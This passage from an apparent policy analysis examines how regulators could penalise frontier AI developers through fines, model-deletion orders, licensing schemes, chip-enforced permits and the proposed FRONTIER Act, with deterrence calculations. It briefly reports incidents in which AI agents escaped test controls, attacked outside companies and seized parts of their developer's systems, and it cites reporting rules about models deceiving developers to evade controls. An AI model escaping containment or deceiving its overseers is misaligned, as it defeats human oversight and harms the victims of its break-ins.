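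The FTC also has no permit to enforce, so it would probably have to show that a company misled people about its safety or harmed them unfairly. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can seek an order, and some of its orders have required companies to delete models. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. An order would therefore place OpenAI or Anthropic under limits set by an overseer, with a penalty for exceeding them, which neither company had in July.

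### State penalties and a developer's revenue

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a safety framework, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The amount depends on the violation's severity, but the maximum does not rise for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

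These laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

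OpenAI's models got around its controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. The test was meant to provoke hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. They objected that a developer might need a full investigation to learn whether it has to report, even though the purpose of a report is to start one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

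In February 2026 his group, the Midas Project, had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in another way, by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation.

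SB 53 makes the limits that a company sets for itself enforceable, which is as close as the state comes to a permit for AI models. But a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so a developer that fears a penalty may make its next framework less specific. At Penn, by contrast, the FDA could hold Wilson to entry rules that the agency had reviewed.

The penalties also differ enormously in size. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. The largest EU fine on that amount would be

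0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million,

or about 11 days of revenue. OpenAI takes in California's maximum of $1 million in about 40 minutes, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation in about two hours. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The earlier deterrence formula compares a penalty with the gain from overreaching on purpose. A developer whose model escapes has made a different choice, about how much to spend on preventing it. Let *q* be the yearly chance of an escape without extra monitoring, *r* the lower chance with it, and *C* its yearly cost. If *p* is the chance that an escape leads to a fine *F*, the monitoring pays for itself when

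(*q* − *r*) × *p* × *F* > *C*.

Suppose that monitoring cuts the chance of an escape from 50 percent to 10 percent, and that a quarter of escapes lead to the maximum fine. The EU fine would then justify spending up to $39 million a year on monitoring (0.4 × 0.25 × $390 million). California's fine would justify only $100,000, which might not pay for one engineer. Developers have other reasons to contain their models. OpenAI's agents also gained control of part of the company's own research systems, and the publicity was terrible.

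A large fine could still discourage developers from looking for break-ins, much as harsh penalties can discourage research institutions from reporting problems. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and the victims it contacted had not noticed them. Experts advising the European Commission already worry that many incidents go unreported. The Commission called a special meeting of their panel in October to discuss models escaping control.

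The Commission has tried to reassure developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It could go further by imposing much larger fines for hidden incidents than for reported ones. The missing RubyGems report is an obvious place to start, because the Commission would be punishing the failure to report the problem, not the search that uncovered it.

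## Deleting a model, and proposals for unauthorized training runs

A developer whose training run exceeded its permit could pay a fine of any size, wait out any suspension, and keep using the model. The closest precedent for taking the model away comes from the FTC, which since 2021 has ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

The FTC accused these companies of breaking duties to consumers, such as the duty not to deceive them. None of the companies had exceeded an authorization, because nobody needs the FTC's permission to train a model.

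### What the FTC made companies destroy

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to train facial-recognition software without their express consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and, according to LexBlog, paid no fine.

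Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement excerpted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. The FTC had let earlier violators keep their algorithms. Deleting only the photos would have achieved much less, because the software had already learned from them. *Position* (2026), a paper on wrongfully acquired training data, argues that companies will continue to break the rules if they can keep the resulting model. When the violation is using too much computing power, there is no dataset to give back, so the model is the main thing a regulator could take.

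| Case | What the company had to destroy | How the FTC could check | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models built with users' biometric data | Sworn statement, a report after a year, records and interviews on request | No fine |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Models built with children's data | Sworn statement | $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Customers' photos and algorithms built with them | Yearly certification by the chief executive | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |

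*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that these orders raised the risk for companies from a fairly small fine to the loss of a vital asset. That is true in principle, but at least two of the three orders probably destroyed little of value. The complaint against WW and its weight-loss app Kurbo never alleged that they had trained a model on children's data, and nobody had identified such a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Rite Aid said it had stopped using its software more than three years before the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*.

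Rite Aid was also an alleged repeat offender. The FTC charged it with violating a 2010 data security order, partly by failing to supervise its contractors properly. The FTC responded with a stricter order.

A newer case shows how late a deletion can come. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and its parent company the week before, without fining them, and had not accused Clarifai of anything. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, but it had almost 12 years to profit from them.

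The FTC relies heavily on the companies' word. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that an outsider cannot easily confirm that a model has been deleted. Someone at Everalbum had to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury, which is a real threat to the person who signs, and the FTC could request records and interview staff for 20 years. But the order did not require an independent expert to look for surviving copies. It is unknown whether any of these companies kept one.

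The FTC may also be moving away from ordering deletion. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Three months earlier, the FTC had set aside an order against the AI writing company Rytr, partly because it burdened AI innovation (Alston & Bird, *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*). That reasoning would apply even more strongly to deletion, which the Rytr order did not involve.

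### Why a frontier model is harder to destroy

A trained model is a set of files, and a developer may keep copies in several data centers. If it has released the model openly, other people have copies too. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) noted that nobody knew how the FTC would treat a company ordered to destroy a model it had already released openly. If a release made a deletion order pointless, a developer that expected an order would have a reason to release its model quickly.

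Other models may also have been trained on the model's answers, and *The Law of Stop* warns that further training can make a derivative hard to recognize. A 90-day deadline like Everalbum's would give a frontier developer time to train one. An order against a frontier model would therefore have to forbid such training from the first day and cover any existing derivatives.

Deleting a model doesn't erase what the staff learned by building it. LexBlog suggested that a large company could rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks, but it was discussing models that cost thousands or millions of dollars to train. Frontier models cost far more, so deleting one would be a substantial penalty. Even so, the engineers would already know which designs worked and could skip the failed experiments. A temporary ban on training, similar to the ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, would at least delay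 their use of that knowledge.

Deleting a model would hurt its customers as Anthropic's customers were hurt in June 2026, when its models went offline for 18 days, except that the loss would be permanent. A regulator could give customers a few months to switch before the deletion and take the developer's profits from those months.

### From declared computing to permission to deploy

Deletion is such a messy remedy that it would be better to stop an oversized training run before it finished. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the highest-risk development might need a licence. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. An imaginary federal agency would run it in five steps:

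1. **Declaration.** The developer reports how much computing it plans to use. The remaining steps apply above 10^26 operations, though the agency could make exceptions for unusual designs.
2. **Permission to train.** The developer applies with the exact number of operations, the model's design and data, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities at points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
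3. **Monitored training.** The developer tests saved copies of the model along the way. If the abilities run far ahead of the forecast, the board can pause the training. Meanwhile the two sides agree on the requirements for release and on tests for each one.
4. **Approval to deploy.** The developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats a sample with full access to the model. If the model passes, the agency lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal.
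5. **Supervision.** Inspectors check that the developer keeps to those conditions. The agency can suspend or revoke the approval, or impose a fine.

The second approval, to sell the model, would help enforce the training permit, because a developer that had exceeded its permit would still need the agency's permission. Similarly, drug companies report trial results most reliably when they want a drug approved.

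Two years later, the main US and EU rules still do not require a permit to train a model. Salvador argued that a regulator able to force recalls is an approval regulator "in all but name". The informal licensing that followed the June 2026 order in the United States supports this argument. The European Commission can also have models withdrawn, but it has not yet used that power, and developers do not seem to wait for its approval.

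### Which breaches an inspector could catch

Salvador graded the obstacles to such a scheme as "shallow", "deep" or, if it was too early to tell, "blurry". Secret oversized training was a shallow obstacle, because a run that large is very expensive and only a few data centers can handle it. The owners of those data centers had to report their location and capacity to the government. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, which would make it harder to split a run between several orders, and inspectors could audit the largest sites.

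These checks would work well against a developer that had no permit at all. They would work much less well against a permit holder that trained for too long. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds,

or about 58 days. A run three times as large would take 174 days in the same building, with the same chips and about the same power supply. If anyone asked about the other 116 days, the developer could say that the chips were serving customers or running small experiments.

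The duty to report data centers, which Salvador's proposal partly relies on, is also no longer in force. It came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Inspectors with access to the developer's records could catch the overrun much more easily, by comparing those records with the declared schedule. Salvador also cites a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for chips to occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which an inspector could check against the developer's account. "Shallow" is a fair grade if the regulator has this kind of access. Without it, detection would probably depend on an employee reporting the overrun.

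A limit on operations also becomes less meaningful over time. Salvador rated this problem as deep, noting that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters had outperformed Gopher, a leading 2021 model with 280 billion. A developer could stay within an old limit and still build something far more capable than the regulator had expected.

Salvador was right to treat unapproved deployment as a deep problem. A developer could drop a required safeguard or deploy a different model from the one the agency approved. It could also use a model secretly inside the company, without a launch or customers. When an engineer has an unapproved model write code, it is hard to tell whether the engineer is testing the model or relying on it. The regulator can't use the second approval as leverage here, because a developer that profits from a model internally may never apply to release it.

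Volkswagen shows how long a company can deceive a regulator that depends on tests. It fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. When regulators asked about the discrepancy, the company gave them false or incomplete explanations, until an employee defied supervisors and told the truth in August 2015. Salvador recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. Regulators could also compare digital fingerprints of the approved model and the one in use, but they would need access to the computers running it.

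### Permits built into chips

Some researchers want chips to enforce the permit. The regulator would issue a digitally signed licence allowing a chip to run for a certain time or number of operations. A secure part of the chip would check the signature, count down the remaining allowance, and slow or stop the chip when it ran out. In the example above, the regulator could issue licences for 60 days. A developer that wanted to train for 174 days would have to ask for more time, so the regulator would not need to discover the overrun itself.

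The chip would still have trouble telling training from ordinary use. If a developer also needed its chips to serve customers, the regulator would have to renew the licences for that, and the developer could use the renewed licences for training instead. Chips already in use may lack the secure parts. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue false licences. A fault in the licensing system could shut down everyone's AI services, including a hospital's.

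The technology was still a proposal when Salvador wrote about it in 2024, citing work by two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025. Later that year it built optional software that can estimate where its chips are. The software could help catch smugglers, but it would not stop a chip from working when a permit expired.

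### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House, would not require a permit to train a model either. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. The very largest would also need continuing assessments by a government-licensed verifier, including of models they used only internally. Covering those models is a sensible response to covert internal use, although the developer would choose and hire its own verifier.

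| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Training or running a frontier model without registering | $10,000 a day |
| Breaking the duties on reporting, audits or verification | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Breaking an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day for each violation |
| Willfully breaking an emergency order | Up to 10 years in prison and a further fine of up to $1 million for each violation |

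The penalty for not registering is $3.65 million a year, which is far too small given that the duty applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The penalties for breaking an emergency order are much more serious, particularly the threat of prison, because a company cannot serve an executive's sentence.

An emergency order could stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model. The commerce secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of an incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An oversized training run alone would not be enough. The order would not destroy the model, and it would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it.

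The bill deals fairly well with descendants. An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model and any new model that its developer trained largely on the original's outputs after receiving the order. A descendant made before the order would be covered only if the secretary named it.

### Constitutional objections

Developers could argue that a model is speech and that requiring a licence to create or publish it is censorship in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but added that what code can do matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A limit on training compute restricts the scale of an industrial process, regardless of what the model later outputs, so it seems easier to defend than a ban on publishing a finished model.

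After the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether an order to delete a model destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only prevents their use. Everalbum had waived its right to challenge the order in court, so its case did not settle the question. A regulator would have a stronger legal position if the permit said that exceeding the limit meant losing the model, because the developer would then have accepted the risk before spending any money.

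The due process objection is that a developer could lose its business before anyone heard its side. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger was too urgent for that, the developer could request a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within another 30, with the burden of proof on the government. The order would have to include the conditions for lifting it.

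This is a great improvement on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which gave no specific findings. But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without ordinary court review. The bill would also stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they might get around this by giving a different reason, such as foreign access.

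### A developer that trains at three times its limit

Suppose a developer has permission to use 10^26 operations and uses 3 × 10^26. Each 10^26 costs $100 million, so the extra training costs $200 million. A model within the limit would have earned $50 million a month for 18 months, while the oversized one earns $80 million. If nobody finds out, the developer gains

18 × ($80 million − $50 million) − $200 million = $340 million

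from breaking its permit.

Suppose the regulator discovers the overrun six months after release. The table shows what each remedy would take away and how much better or worse off the developer would be than if it had obeyed the permit. The last column shows how likely discovery and punishment would have to be for the overrun to lose money on average.

| Remedy | Takes away | Compared with obeying | Chance of punishment needed |
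|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Nothing | $340 million ahead | No chance is high enough |
| Fine of $1 million for each of the 116 extra days | $116 million | $224 million ahead | No chance is high enough |
| Three-month suspension | $240 million | $100 million ahead | No chance is high enough |
| Return to a copy saved at 10^26 operations | $360 million | $20 million behind | 94% |
| The same, plus the extra earnings so far | $540 million | $200 million behind | 63% |
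| Deletion, then retraining within the limit | $610 million | $270 million behind | 56% |
| The same, plus the extra earnings so far | $790 million | $450 million behind | 43% |

The figure for deletion assumes that retraining costs another $100 million and takes three months, during which the developer earns nothing. The developer then earns $50 million a month instead of $80 million. The figure for the saved copy is slightly favorable to the developer, because a model stopped a third of the way through a long run may be worse than a model whose run was planned to be that short.

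With these numbers, even deletion would not deter a developer that expected a 50 percent chance of punishment. The regulator would have to take away more than $680 million, so it would need to delete the model and either add a fine of over $70 million or take the early earnings.

The regulator would also have to find any models the developer had trained using the oversized one. Suppose the developer had already used it to train a smaller model that could earn $70 million a month. If the regulator deleted only the original, the developer would lose $10 million a month for the remaining year, or $120 million. Leaving aside the cost of training the smaller model, the developer would still be $220 million better off than if it had obeyed its permit.
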